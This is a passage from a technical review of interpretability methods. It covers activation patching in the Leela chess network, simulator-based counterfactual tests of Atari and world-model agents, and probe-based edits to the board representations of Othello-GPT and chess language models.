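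The rule has exceptions. In 11222 and 12223 puzzles, patching L12H17 had a strong effect and patching L12H12 had almost none. In 12334 and 12344 puzzles, the weights that mattered in L12H12 also did not follow the expected pattern. Cruz formed the rule partly from the data it describes, so it needs testing on new puzzles.

The evidence for the seventh move, the player's fourth turn, is thin. Patching its square had a small effect, and a probe located the move only slightly better than a probe trained on a random network. To get 2,200 seven-move puzzles, Cruz had to loosen the filters, allowing the weak network to assign the first move a probability of up to 20% and dropping the condition on the reply. The effects could therefore be small partly because these puzzles are easier and require less look-ahead from Leela.

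Cruz also noticed that in the last layer, patching squares outside the winning line often had a larger effect than before. The square responsible was usually where Leela wanted to move on the edited board. The patch therefore introduced a competing move as well as removing information about the original best move. Step 5 limits this problem by discarding edits that create a much better alternative, but Leela still prefers some move on every edited board. In late layers, a fall in log odds may therefore reflect the new candidate as well as the loss of the old one.

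### Puzzles with two good moves

A single winning line can't show whether Leela considers alternatives. Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves at least a 30% probability and was confident about how each line would continue. The first and third moves of both lines had to land on four different squares. Cruz excluded checkmates. The edits also had to make both first moves less likely, because an edit that affected only one would treat the two lines differently. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles met the requirements, and the result for each pattern is based on 36 to 111 puzzles.

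Patching the square of one first move made the other first move more likely. Patching the square of the third move in one line often had the same effect. Cruz concluded that Leela considers both lines.

This doesn't require Leela to compare them. Its move probabilities must add up to 100%, so lowering one move's probability raises the others. If two moves start at 50% each and a patch lowers the score of one by 1, the other rises to 73% even if Leela evaluated the two separately. Cruz's ablations also suggest separate processing, since L12H12 carried information within each line but not between them.

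Cruz then wanted 112 puzzles with two first moves that each lead to mate. None of the Lichess puzzles seemed to qualify, so Cruz made some by hand. On these, Leela sometimes chose neither mate, and L12H12 now linked the third move of one line to the first move of the other. Without natural examples, it is hard to tell whether this is how Leela handles competing mates or a response to positions unlike those in its training data.

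### Boards without a history

Leela normally receives the seven previous boards as well as the current one, but an edited board has no real game history. If a researcher adds a pawn on h6 only to the current board, the pawn appears from nowhere on the last move. If the researcher adds it to all eight boards, it may occupy a square that another piece passed through, or block a check that a player had to answer.

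Jenner and colleagues tried three substitutes for the history: zeros, copies of the current board, and an invented but legal sequence. The choice hardly affected Leela's output in most positions, but in some it had a large effect, for reasons they couldn't identify. In those positions, patching would have mixed the effect of the edit with that of the substitute.

This is why they finetuned Leela to work without history. The finetuned network matched the original at playing games and solving puzzles, and some attention heads they had already studied seemed to work as before. This is only informal evidence that the internal mechanism survived, because two networks can play equally well using different mechanisms. Cruz's results don't provide an independent check, because they come from the same finetuned network.

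Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, returned to the original network. Lichess puzzles come from real games, so they downloaded each game to recover the earlier boards. They then patched under three settings:

| Network | History of the original board | History of the edited board |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Real game | Same real game |
| Original | Copies of the current board | Copies of the edited board |
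| Finetuned | Ignored | Ignored |

In the first setting, the two inputs usefully differ only in the current board, but no legal move leads from the last board in the history to the edited one. A patch could therefore carry a signal, absent from the original run, that something impossible has happened. The second setting avoids this difference because neither history contains any movement, although both histories are unusual. History doesn't matter in the third setting.

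All three gave the same qualitative results, so neither the impossible last step nor the finetuning is likely to have produced the main pattern. The sizes of the effects may still differ.

### Puzzles that Leela solves midway and then gets wrong

Sandmann and colleagues also studied puzzles that Leela fails, using a version of the logit lens, a technique for reading a network's provisional answer from an intermediate layer. They set the output of all later attention and MLP components to zero and passed the result to the part of Leela that scores moves. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in some intermediate layer but not in the final output.

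The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved under similar filters. After the correct first move, Leela gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%. This gave the researchers good reason to look for the correct line, which avoids the problem that led Jenner and colleagues to exclude failures.

The filters for edited boards had to change because Leela may already give the correct move in a forgotten puzzle a probability below 10%. Requiring the edit to bring it below 10% would then achieve nothing. Sandmann and colleagues instead required the move's log odds to fall by at least 1. A fall of 1 would take a move from 20% to about 8%. They also required the player's position to become worse by more than 0.1, whereas Jenner and colleagues had only ruled out large improvements.

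The search found a suitable edit for 7,460 forgotten puzzles and 20,670 solved ones. The researchers then excluded any puzzle where a move in the winning line landed on the edited square, or where a move from the third onwards landed on the first move's target square. That left 5,597 forgotten puzzles and 12,080 solved ones. The patching results leave out about a third of the forgotten puzzles and half of the solved ones. The researchers took this exclusion rule from Jenner and colleagues, whose averages may therefore also cover only a subset of their puzzles.

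Patching showed the same sequence as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's square was important in the middle and late layers, then the first move's square became more important. To estimate how often look-ahead was present, Sandmann and colleagues checked whether patching the third move's square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. It did in 85.9% of forgotten puzzles, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Probes located the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

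They then tested whether the correct intermediate answer depended on this information. They took the 2,068 puzzles that passed the patching test and still had the correct move on top in the second-to-last layer. In these they removed attention weights and counted how often the correct move lost first place:

| Weights removed | Correct move lost first place |
|---|---|
| Third-to-first link in L12H12 | 29.9% |
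| All 4,095 other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| Largest other weight in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| Third-to-first links in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| Largest other weight in each of those heads | 7.5% |

L13H3 partly backs up L12H12, so testing either head alone understates how much the answer depends on look-ahead. Information may take other routes too, so even 44.4% is a lower bound for these puzzles. However, the patching test raises the figure. Removing both links displaced the correct move in 32.2% of all 3,781 forgotten puzzles where it ranked first at that layer, compared with 8.4% for the control.

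Leela therefore seems to find the right line in many forgotten puzzles and then choose a different move. The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and Leela's final choice is a quiet move in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues found that late layers increasingly favour moves that keep the player's king safe and reduce the opponent's threats. When they changed the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change made Leela solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

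A large patching effect at the third move's square can therefore show that look-ahead influences Leela's output without showing that it decides the move. The original dataset could not have revealed this difference because Jenner and colleagues included only puzzles where Leela's final choice was correct.

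## Counterfactuals produced by re-running a simulator

The chess researchers edited a position and gave it to Leela as it stood. A simulator can also play on from an edit, much as an interpreter runs an edited program. The researcher saves the environment's state, changes something, lets the rules run forward, and gives the network the resulting observations. In symbols,

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t), \qquad o_t = h(s_t)$$

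where s<sub>t</sub> is the state at time t, a<sub>t</sub> is the action taken, F applies the rules, and h produces the observation o<sub>t</sub>, such as the picture on a screen. The researcher can either replace the action a<sub>t</sub> with another legal one or overwrite part of the state s<sub>t</sub>.

### Changing an action or overwriting the state

In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. If a researcher goes back ten frames, moves the paddle left instead of right and re-runs the game, the new screen is one that a player could have seen. Changing an action always gives a reachable state, as long as the saved state was reachable and the later actions are legal. Overwriting the state directly can produce an unreachable one, such as a ball inside an unbroken block of bricks. Running the game forward from that position would not make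 it one that legal play could have produced.

Overwriting is more precise than changing an action because the researcher can change one variable and show the network the result at once. An action needs at least one step to have any effect, and by then the rules may have changed other things too. In Othello, for example, replacing one move changes at least two squares.

The side effects grow as the simulator runs. Suppose a ball starts at position 0 and moves right by 1 unit per step towards a wall at 5. After three steps it is at 3, still moving right. If the researcher doubles its speed at the start, it hits the wall during the third step and ends at 4, moving left. Changing the speed has also changed the ball's position, its direction and whether it has hit the wall. If a network responds differently to the two runs, any of these changes could be the reason.

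The researcher must also decide what to do about later actions. Replaying the original actions holds the player's choices fixed, but some may no longer be legal or sensible, such as moving the paddle to where the ball used to be. Letting the player choose again gives more natural behaviour but adds the player's reactions to the difference between the runs. If the game has random events, both runs should use the same random numbers, or they will also differ by chance.

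### Testing explanations of Atari agents

An early use of this method was to check claims based on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 11 papers that used such maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about game-playing agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

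Researchers often make saliency maps by blurring or masking pixels, which can produce pictures that no state of the game would generate. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers set the game's state directly. They overwrote the state and let the program draw the screen as usual. Their agents played Breakout and Amidar, a game in which the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. They tested three explanations that the maps seemed to support:

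| Explanation | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent aims at tunnels through the bricks | Moved the bricks sideways, then the ball and paddle too | Saliency did not follow the tunnel consistently |
| The agent uses the displayed score to guide its route | Reset, randomised, fixed or counted down the score | Performance fell by varying amounts, but saliency hardly changed |
| The agent watches for nearby enemies | Moved enemies closer or further away | Saliency was almost unrelated to distance |

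The tests supported none of the three explanations. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency was between −0.06 and 0.04. The correlation was also weak in ordinary play, so recording a game without moving any enemies would have cast doubt on the distance explanation.

The score experiment shows most clearly how a saliency map can mislead. The agent often died early when the displayed score was wrong, so its behaviour depended on the score. But the score's saliency looked much the same whether performance fell a little or a lot. The size of the fall is also hard to interpret, because a score that counts down from 3,000 does not occur in real play and may have disrupted the agent simply by being unfamiliar.

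These experiments are stronger evidence against the saliency maps than against the explanations. In Breakout, Atrey and colleagues measured the saliency of the tunnel but not where the agent sent the ball. The agent might aim at tunnels in the places where it usually digs them but fail to recognise one elsewhere.

Atrey and colleagues also warn about "fat-hand" interventions, which unintentionally alter other relevant parts of the system. Their example is teleporting the player, which would also change its distance from every enemy. Moving the bricks in Breakout changes where the tunnel is relative to the ball and paddle, so it helped to move the ball and paddle too. They expect repeated changes to work poorly with agents that have a memory, which may retain information from before the change.

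### Comparing a network's predictions with the simulator's

World models are networks that learn to predict how an environment will develop. Researchers can check whether an edit to such a network has the right effect by making the corresponding change in a simulator and computing what should follow.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) studied two networks trained to predict frames of Breakout and Pong. Zhang trained probes to read the ball and paddle positions from the networks' activations, then shifted one network's activations along the directions the probes had found. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97. Zhang concluded that the network uses these representations.

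This correlation is weak evidence because Zhang measured how much the predictions changed, not whether they changed correctly. Zhang used the KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. For small shifts, it grows roughly with the square of the shift's size along almost any direction that affects the output. A purely quadratic curve, sampled evenly from zero, has a correlation of about 0.97 with the shift's size, the same as Zhang's result. A stricter test would move the ball in the game itself, draw the next frame, and check whether the edited network predicts it.

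In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) ran a test of this kind outside Atari. Their simulator has two discs that move around a box and can collide. They trained a network with a 192-number internal state to predict the discs' motion. For each test, they changed one component of one disc's velocity in the simulator and ran the simulator for 12 more steps. They then edited the network's internal state once, with the edit restricted to four dimensions, and compared the network's next 12 predictions with the simulator's results.

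They first showed the network the changed velocity as an ordinary observation and checked that its predictions followed the simulator. This check is useful because, if a network can't predict the consequences of a change it has observed, a failed internal edit is little evidence about where it stores the variable.

Liu and Chen did not require later positions to stay the same, since the simulator showed how they should change. They analysed runs without contact separately from those where the discs made contact in the original run. These are the shares of cases that passed all the criteria on three newly trained networks:

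| Network | No contact | Contact in the original run |
|---|---|---|
| First | 87% | 91% |
| Second | 100% | 92% |
| Third | 71% | 97% |

Only the third network's result without contact fell below the standard set in advance. Random edits of the same size failed on all three networks.

Edits to position were much less convincing. The intended edit passed the basic comparison with the simulator, but so did a random edit and no edit. The changes were at most 0.2 units, so the original and altered futures were probably too similar to tell apart with this test. The test should therefore require the edited prediction to be closer to the altered run than to the original one, and closer to the altered run than the prediction after a random edit is.

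The success with velocity may not extend to networks trained only on ordinary data. Under the simulator's rules, velocity changes only in a collision, but Liu and Chen included changes without collisions in the training data. Their network had therefore learned to continue from the kind of overwritten state they tested it on.

### Two histories that lead to one board

In Othello, the move lists d3, c3, c4, c5 and c4, c3, d3, c5 lead to the same board with Black to play, so the rules allow the same continuations. Both lists also end with the same move. If a network tracks only the board, then once it has computed the board, patching its activation at the last move from one game into the other should not change its predictions. Any change would show that the network also uses something else about the history.

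Pairs of move histories that reach the same board are a useful control for experiments that change the board. The lists d3, c3, f5, e3 and d3, e3, f5, c3 give boards that differ only on d4, but the lists also differ in move order. If a patch between these games changes the output, either difference could be responsible. A patch between two histories with the same board estimates the effect of move order alone.

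*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases two tests on this idea. The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state. It samples 30 continuations from the network after the first history, using only moves with a probability above 1%, and checks that each move also has a probability above 1% after the second. If any move fails, the pair scores zero. The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states and looks for continuations that are legal after only one of them. Both tests are necessary because a network that ignored its input would get a perfect score on the compression test.

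Checking only whether the next move is legal does not show whether a network tracks the board. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, until the board is full. A network that always gives every column the same probability uses no information about the board, yet it suggests a legal move in over 99% of states because the columns are rarely full.

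They applied both tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained. In the table, precision measures what share of the differences the network draws between two boards are real, and recall measures what share of the real differences it finds.

| Network | Same board treated alike | Precision on different boards | Recall on different boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
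| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random legal games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Their experiment with replaced moves showed a similar contrast. When each move had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal one, 66% of the championship network's games stayed legal. About 55% of 60-move games would have no replacements, so only about a quarter of the games with at least one replacement stayed legal. At a 10% chance, 5% of the championship network's games stayed legal, compared with 97% for the network trained on random games.

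Random training data does not guarantee a good result. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on directions through Manhattan. The network trained on random routes distinguished different states almost perfectly, but it treated histories that led to the same state alike only half the time. It scored 100% on a test that checked only the next turn.

### What the Othello contrast does and doesn't show

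The test is very strict, so the championship network could have learned something about the board and still scored 0.00. If 50 moves remain in the game, 30 continuations contain about 1,500 moves. If one move in a thousand fell below the threshold after the second history, about 78% of pairs would fail.

The threshold also affects the two networks differently. Players in championship games avoid bad moves, so a network trained on those games is likely to give many legal moves a probability near zero. If a move had a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other, the test would count this as a failure to recognise the board. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, criticise the threshold as arbitrary and note that a network trained on strong games has no way to separate illegal moves from bad ones. The results with replaced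 moves are better evidence of a weakness, because they are based on counts of illegal games and don't depend on small differences in probability.

The test boards came from 1,000 random games. This is a second disadvantage for the championship network, since experts would seldom reach many of those boards. The network may recognise that two familiar openings lead to the same board but fail to do so for unfamiliar ones. Testing both networks on pairs of openings from random and championship games would show whether this is so.

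The amount of training data differed too. The championship set has about 140,000 games, while the random network trained on 20 million, according to Cao and colleagues. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained several networks on different amounts of the same data and tested each on the kind of game it had learned from. These are the shares of illegal predictions for a GPT-2 network trained from scratch:

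| Training games | Championship | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| 200,000 | Not available | 13.6% |
| 2 million | Not available | 10.4% |
| Full set | 5.6% | Below 0.1% |

When both networks were trained on 20,000 games, the one trained on random play made more illegal predictions. It did better only with the full set, so the contrast that Vafa and colleagues found may be due as much to the amount of data as to its randomness.

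Balogh and Jelasity trained some chess networks on random games and others on human or engine games, then played legal moves against them until the network made an illegal reply or the game ended. Against random moves, a network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 67% of games, compared with 11% for one trained on 16 million human games. With 500,000 training games each, the rates were 95% for the network trained on random games and 82% for the one trained on high-quality games.

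These figures show that random training games don't always make a network more reliable in unusual positions. Against an opponent that chose moves to provoke an illegal reply, the network trained on 10 million random games failed 97% of the time. The figures concern only the network's top choice, so they don't directly contradict the Othello results. A network trained on random games gives all legal moves similar probabilities, so a small error can put an illegal move first.

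### When two identical boards should be treated differently

The control works only if the board contains everything that matters, which is not the case in chess. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) trains networks to track the pieces, whose turn it is, castling rights, en passant and two move counters. If White moves a rook and later returns it, the board can look the same as before, but the castling rights differ, so a network should treat the two histories differently.

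Earlier moves can also help a network predict human moves, because they can reveal a player's plans and weaknesses. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that adding the previous seven boards to the input substantially improved predictions of human moves, and that adding more gave no significant gain. A championship network could likewise infer the players' strength from the opening. It would then reasonably predict different moves on the same board after different openings.

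Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, use a more general rule for deciding which histories a network should treat alike. Leaving aside inputs that someone sets from outside, such as a camera's viewpoint, two histories x and x′ belong together when

$$P(\text{future observations} \mid x) = P(\text{future observations} \mid x')$$

This grouping, called the causal state, is the least information a network must keep to predict as well as possible. The simulator's state determines the causal state but may contain more information. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why edits based on a simulator's variables worked in some of their Othello variants and simulated scenes and failed in others.

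### The simulator's variables may not be the network's

A simulator makes it easy to change the variables its programmers chose, but the network may represent the environment using different ones. Breakout's program can store the bricks individually, with no variable for a tunnel. An agent might respond to the tunnel as a whole, to particular bricks, or to some unnamed visual pattern. Atrey and colleagues similarly warn that an agent's concepts may differ from the variables of its environment.

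The network's variables can also be coarser than the simulator's. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks on small artificial tasks and examined how they generalised. In Othello, the networks tended to group together boards with the same legal next moves, even when the discs differed. Flipping a disc without changing the legal moves might therefore have little effect on such a network. A researcher who made only such edits could wrongly conclude that the network ignores the disc, even though it responds whenever the legal moves depend on that disc.

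Testing several edits helps to show whether the network tracks the contents of a square or the legal moves. Some edits should change the disc on the square but not the legal moves, and others should change both. If only the edits that change both affect the network, legal moves describe what it tracks better than the contents of the square do.

### How discarding failed edits biases the sample

Researchers often make random changes and discard those that break the rules. The edits that survive can differ systematically from those that don't. Take the Othello opening d3, e3. Black had three other possible first moves, and each flips one disc:

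| New first move | Disc it flips | Is White's e3 still legal? |
|---|---|---|
| c4 | d4 | Yes |
| e6 | e5 | No |
| f5 | e5 | No |

The original first move, d3, flips the disc on d4. If a researcher replaces that move and keeps only legal games, the only replacement left is c4, which also flips d4. The disc on e5 is therefore white after the first move in every remaining game, so the experiment can't show how the network responds to a change in that disc, even though the researcher chose the replacements without regard to it.

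The problem gets worse as more moves follow the edit. If each later move has a 90% chance of remaining legal, only about 12% of edited games stay legal for 20 more moves. The sample then favours late edits and edits with few consequences. Vafa and colleagues avoided replaying fixed moves by looking for boards that at least two of their random games had reached. This method favours early positions, because random games soon diverge. Filters on a simulator's training data have a similar effect. Brodjian and colleagues rejected every simulated scene in which discs would collide, so their networks never saw a collision.

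Drawing new legal moves after the edit keeps more of the sample but changes more of each game. Researchers who replay the original moves instead can report how many edits they discarded because the resulting game broke the rules. They can also compare the kept and discarded edits on properties such as the stage of the game and the number of discs flipped. If the two groups differ, a result for the kept edits may not hold for the discarded ones.

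## Editing the internal representation instead of the input

A latent intervention leaves the input unchanged, so the researcher never has to discard an edit because it makes a later move illegal. In Othello, the researcher can keep the original moves and edit only the activations that represent one disc, even if no legal game would lead to the resulting board.

No rules engine can check an edited activation. The researcher must first work out how the network represents the disc, and any mistake there carries over into the experiment.

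### Flipping a disc inside Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues started with probes that read the contents of each square from the residual stream. The probes were small nonlinear networks. At the seventh of Othello-GPT's eight layers, they were wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The researchers then used the probes to write a new board into the network:

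1. Run Othello-GPT on a game as far as layer 4 and take the activation at the last move.
2. Adjust the activation by gradient descent until the probe reports a board with one disc flipped.
3. Let the next layer compute its output, adjust that in the same way, and continue to layer 8.

Each adjustment has the form

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

where x is the activation, p(x) is the probe's prediction, B′ is the edited board, 𝓛 measures how far the prediction is from that board, and α is the step size. Ordinary training would change the probe to fit the activation. Here the probe stays fixed and the activation changes.

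Later layers tend to undo a single edit because they can still draw on unedited activations from earlier moves. In one example, the probe showed the new colour on c4 straight after an edit at layer 5, but the old colour one layer later. After more edits, the network stopped restoring the old colour. The starting layer also matters. Before layer 4, the network's representation of the board is still unreliable, and near the end, too few layers remain for the edited board to change the predicted moves.

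To score an edit, the researchers counted the legal moves on the edited board and took the same number of top predictions from the network. The score was the number of illegal moves among those predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them.

| Edited boards | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

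Every illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so it counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors per board therefore means about six illegal moves per 100 boards. The edits worked at least as well on unreachable boards, which suggests that the network applies a general rule to whatever board it represents.

The researchers also used these edits to find which squares a prediction depends on. They changed each square in turn and measured how far the probability of one move fell. For the network trained on random games, the squares that made the move legal stood out. However, the method can miss such squares when a move encloses discs along two lines, because breaking only one line leaves the move legal.

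### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, so Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT's representation of the board was nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the problem was the choice of labels. When they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or the opponent, the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

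Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, which explains the difference. Suppose the activation shifts by +v when the disc on d4 belongs to the player about to move, and by −v when it belongs to the opponent. A black disc then produces +v before Black's moves and −v before White's, so v consistently marks the disc as "mine" even though no fixed direction marks it as black. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) remeasured the black/white probe and found that knowing where the players had placed their discs was enough to explain its 0.745 accuracy.

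When a probe labels squares "mine", "yours" or "empty", an edit needs no gradient descent. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for one of these labels to the residual stream at every layer, multiplied by a chosen strength. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the nonlinear method. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 0.11. Without an edit, the average was about 2.7 in both cases. Erasing has no equivalent in the input, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) builds each direction from one vector for the square and another for the colour.

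The network also represents more than the contents of the squares. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for whether a disc flipped on the latest move. Subtracting it for a disc that had just flipped reduced the average error, measured against the board with that disc changed, from 1.686 to 0.486. If a researcher edits such a disc's colour but leaves this direction alone, the new colour may conflict with the flip information, much as a chess position is inconsistent if the rook has moved but White can still castle with it.

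### Boards that a probe can read but an edit can't change

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, used a stricter test that needs only reachable boards. They took a game with two possible next moves and ran the network on the game continued with the second move. They then edited one layer's activation to represent the board after the first move, and compared the output with that of a real run on the first move. The real run gives a score for every move, so the test compares these scores as well as which moves are legal.

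The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no effect, even though linear probes there were 99.5% accurate. A network with a single layer usually played legal moves, and probes could read much of the board from it, but editing that internal board did not change its moves. A four-layer network with one attention head per layer behaved much like the full eight-layer one.

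Hazineh and colleagues concluded that shallow networks don't use the board to choose moves, but the edit may have come too late to show whether they do. In a one-layer network, the probe reads the output of the only layer, and only the final scoring step follows. If that layer worked out the board and the legal moves together, the legal moves were already determined before the edit. Edits to the last layers of the larger network could also come too late, because the network may have used the board in earlier layers.

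### Deleting a chess piece

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks with 8 and 16 layers on the text of 16 million human chess games. For each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the network intended to move, subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square, and sampled five moves. These are the shares of legal moves:

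| Network | Altered board, no edit | Altered board, edited | Original board, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 85.4% |

This test is easier to pass than one that flips an Othello disc. Most other moves stay legal when a piece disappears, so a network that only stopped moving the piece would score well without treating its square as empty. The last column helps rule this out. For the 16-layer network, the share of legal moves was 6.6 percentage points higher on the altered board than on the original, so at least 6.6% of its moves were legal only because the piece was gone. One example is a queen moving to the deleted pawn's square.

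The edits also had side effects. After one edit deleted a pawn on c2, the probes read the other pawns less clearly. Editing a single layer of the 8-layer network gave these results:

| Edited layer | Legal moves on the altered board |
|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 7.7% |
| Layer 2 | 23.0% |
| Layer 4 | 73.4% |
| Layer 5 (the best) | 85.5% |
| Layer 6 | 77.2% |
| Layer 8 (the last) | 42.5% |

The last layer's result is close to the 41.0% that the network scores without an edit. In the first two layers, the edit did worse than making no edit, so it must have damaged the network's output.

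Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, deleted pieces in a similar way from a 12-layer chess network's internal representation of the board, but measured the total probability that the network gave to continuations that were legal on the altered board. This averaged 0.41 without an edit and 0.888 with one. The probe's vector left the network's first choice unchanged in only 0.05% of cases, compared with 98.75% for a random vector of the same length, so the direction of the edit matters as well as its size.

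They also added activations from six tokens later in the same game to the current activations. The later activations came from a real position, but the network then gave only 0.62 of its probability to legal continuations on the later board. Unlike activation patching, which replaces the current activations, this method produced a mixture of two positions.

One of their examples shows how much a legality score can miss. After White moves a pawn to e4 and Black replies with a pawn to d5, the network assigns a 75.8% probability to capturing the d5 pawn. The researchers edited four squares so that Black's pawns appeared on d7 and e5 instead of d5 and e7, which leaves White's e4 pawn with no legal move. The network then assigned a 76% probability to moving the d2 pawn, which is legal. But the edited board matches the position after Black replies with e5, and human players most often answer that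 by bringing out the knight from g1. The network may therefore not have treated the edited board as it would the same position in a real game. Running it on the real opening and comparing the two outputs would test this.

The researcher must also choose how strong to make the edit. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that the strength should shrink exponentially as the input gets longer to keep the output valid. Karvonen got legal moves about 98% of the time by searching for a strength that worked in each position, so this figure is an upper limit.

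### Using one game's directions to edit another game's board

A successful edit may not show that its direction is the one the network uses. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on a mix of ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, only the two outermost discs of an enclosed row flip, and in another, enclosed discs disappear. Probes trained on one game could be used to edit the network's representation of the other game's board nearly as well as that game's own probes.

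Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network shares one representation of the board between the games. But for the variant with disappearing discs, the two games' directions were only moderately alike, with a cosine similarity of about 0.67. The researchers pushed the activations at all eight layers with a strength of 5, which they acknowledge may be more than necessary. If both directions have length 1, a push of 5 along one moves the activation 3.35 along the other, so a strong edit can succeed even if its direction is quite inaccurate.

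Another of their experiments changed the predicted moves without editing the network's internal board. Some move lists are legal both in ordinary Othello and in the variant where only the outermost discs flip, but lead to a different board in each. At layer 5, the researchers added a direction representing which game was in progress. The network shifted towards moves legal in the variant, while the probes' readings of the variant's board hardly changed. So if an edit makes the network predict the legal moves of a different board, that doesn't prove the edit worked by changing the network's internal board.

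### Scoring an internal edit against a simulator

Brodjian and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of what a probe can read and what an edit can control. They trained the same eight-layer transformer on several environments. They then changed one fact in a simulator, made the matching edit inside the network in one of three ways, and compared the network's next prediction with the simulator's.

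Pseudoinverse injection uses a linear probe, which reads the state as Wz + b from the activation z. To reach a target state s*, it sets

$$z^* = z + \alpha W^{+}\big(s^* - (Wz + b)\big)$$

where W<sup>+</sup> is the pseudoinverse of W. At α = 1, this is the smallest change that makes the probe read the target exactly.

Gradient steering uses a nonlinear probe f and takes 100 small steps towards the target, much as Li and colleagues did:

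$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\,\nabla_z \mathcal{L}\big(f(z), s^*\big)$$

The inverse map uses no probe. Brodjian and colleagues trained a small network g to predict the activation from the simulator's state, then overwrote the activation with its prediction for the edited state:

$$z^* = g(s^*)$$

They fitted all three on ordinary pairs of states and activations. DAS, by contrast, trains on the output it is supposed to produce.

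A small example shows how pseudoinverse injection can produce the intended probe output and still fail. Suppose a probe computes a position as 3z<sub>1</sub> + 4z<sub>2</sub>, and the activation is (1, 1), which gives 7. To make the probe output 12, the method changes the activation to (1.6, 1.8). But infinitely many other activations, such as (4, 0), also give 12. If the network produces something close to (4, 0) when the position is actually 12, its later layers may not respond correctly to (1.6, 1.8).

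Brodjian and colleagues scored each edit in two ways. The first looks only at the part of the output that should change:

$$\text{Edit Index} = \frac{d_{\text{unedited}} - d_{\text{edited}}}{d_{\text{unedited}} + d_{\text{edited}}}$$

Here d<sub>edited</sub> is the distance from the network's prediction to the simulator's result after the edit, and d<sub>unedited</sub> is the distance to the result without the edit. The index is +1 if the prediction matches the edited world and −1 if it matches the original one. The second score, Edit Fidelity, is the proportion by which the edit reduces the error over the whole output. It detects edits that make the intended change but spoil the rest of the output. An edit succeeds if its index is at least 0.4 and its fidelity at least 0.25.

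### Simpler rules make the board harder to edit

The researchers trained networks on ordinary Othello and on three simpler versions. In two of the simpler versions, a player may place a disc next to any disc of the same colour without enclosing anything. In two of them, discs never flip. Each edit changed the colour of one disc after 20 moves. The probe score below is 0 for always guessing the most common contents of each square and 1 for a perfect reading. The other columns give the Edit Index.

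| Rules | Linear probe | Pseudoinverse | Gradient | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Ordinary placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

Edits failed only on the board that probes read perfectly. Every network predicted legal moves almost as well as possible, so poor play doesn't explain the failure. Without flips, a disc keeps the colour of the player who placed it, so the board can be read almost directly from the moves. In the last version, probes scored 1.000 even on an untrained network.

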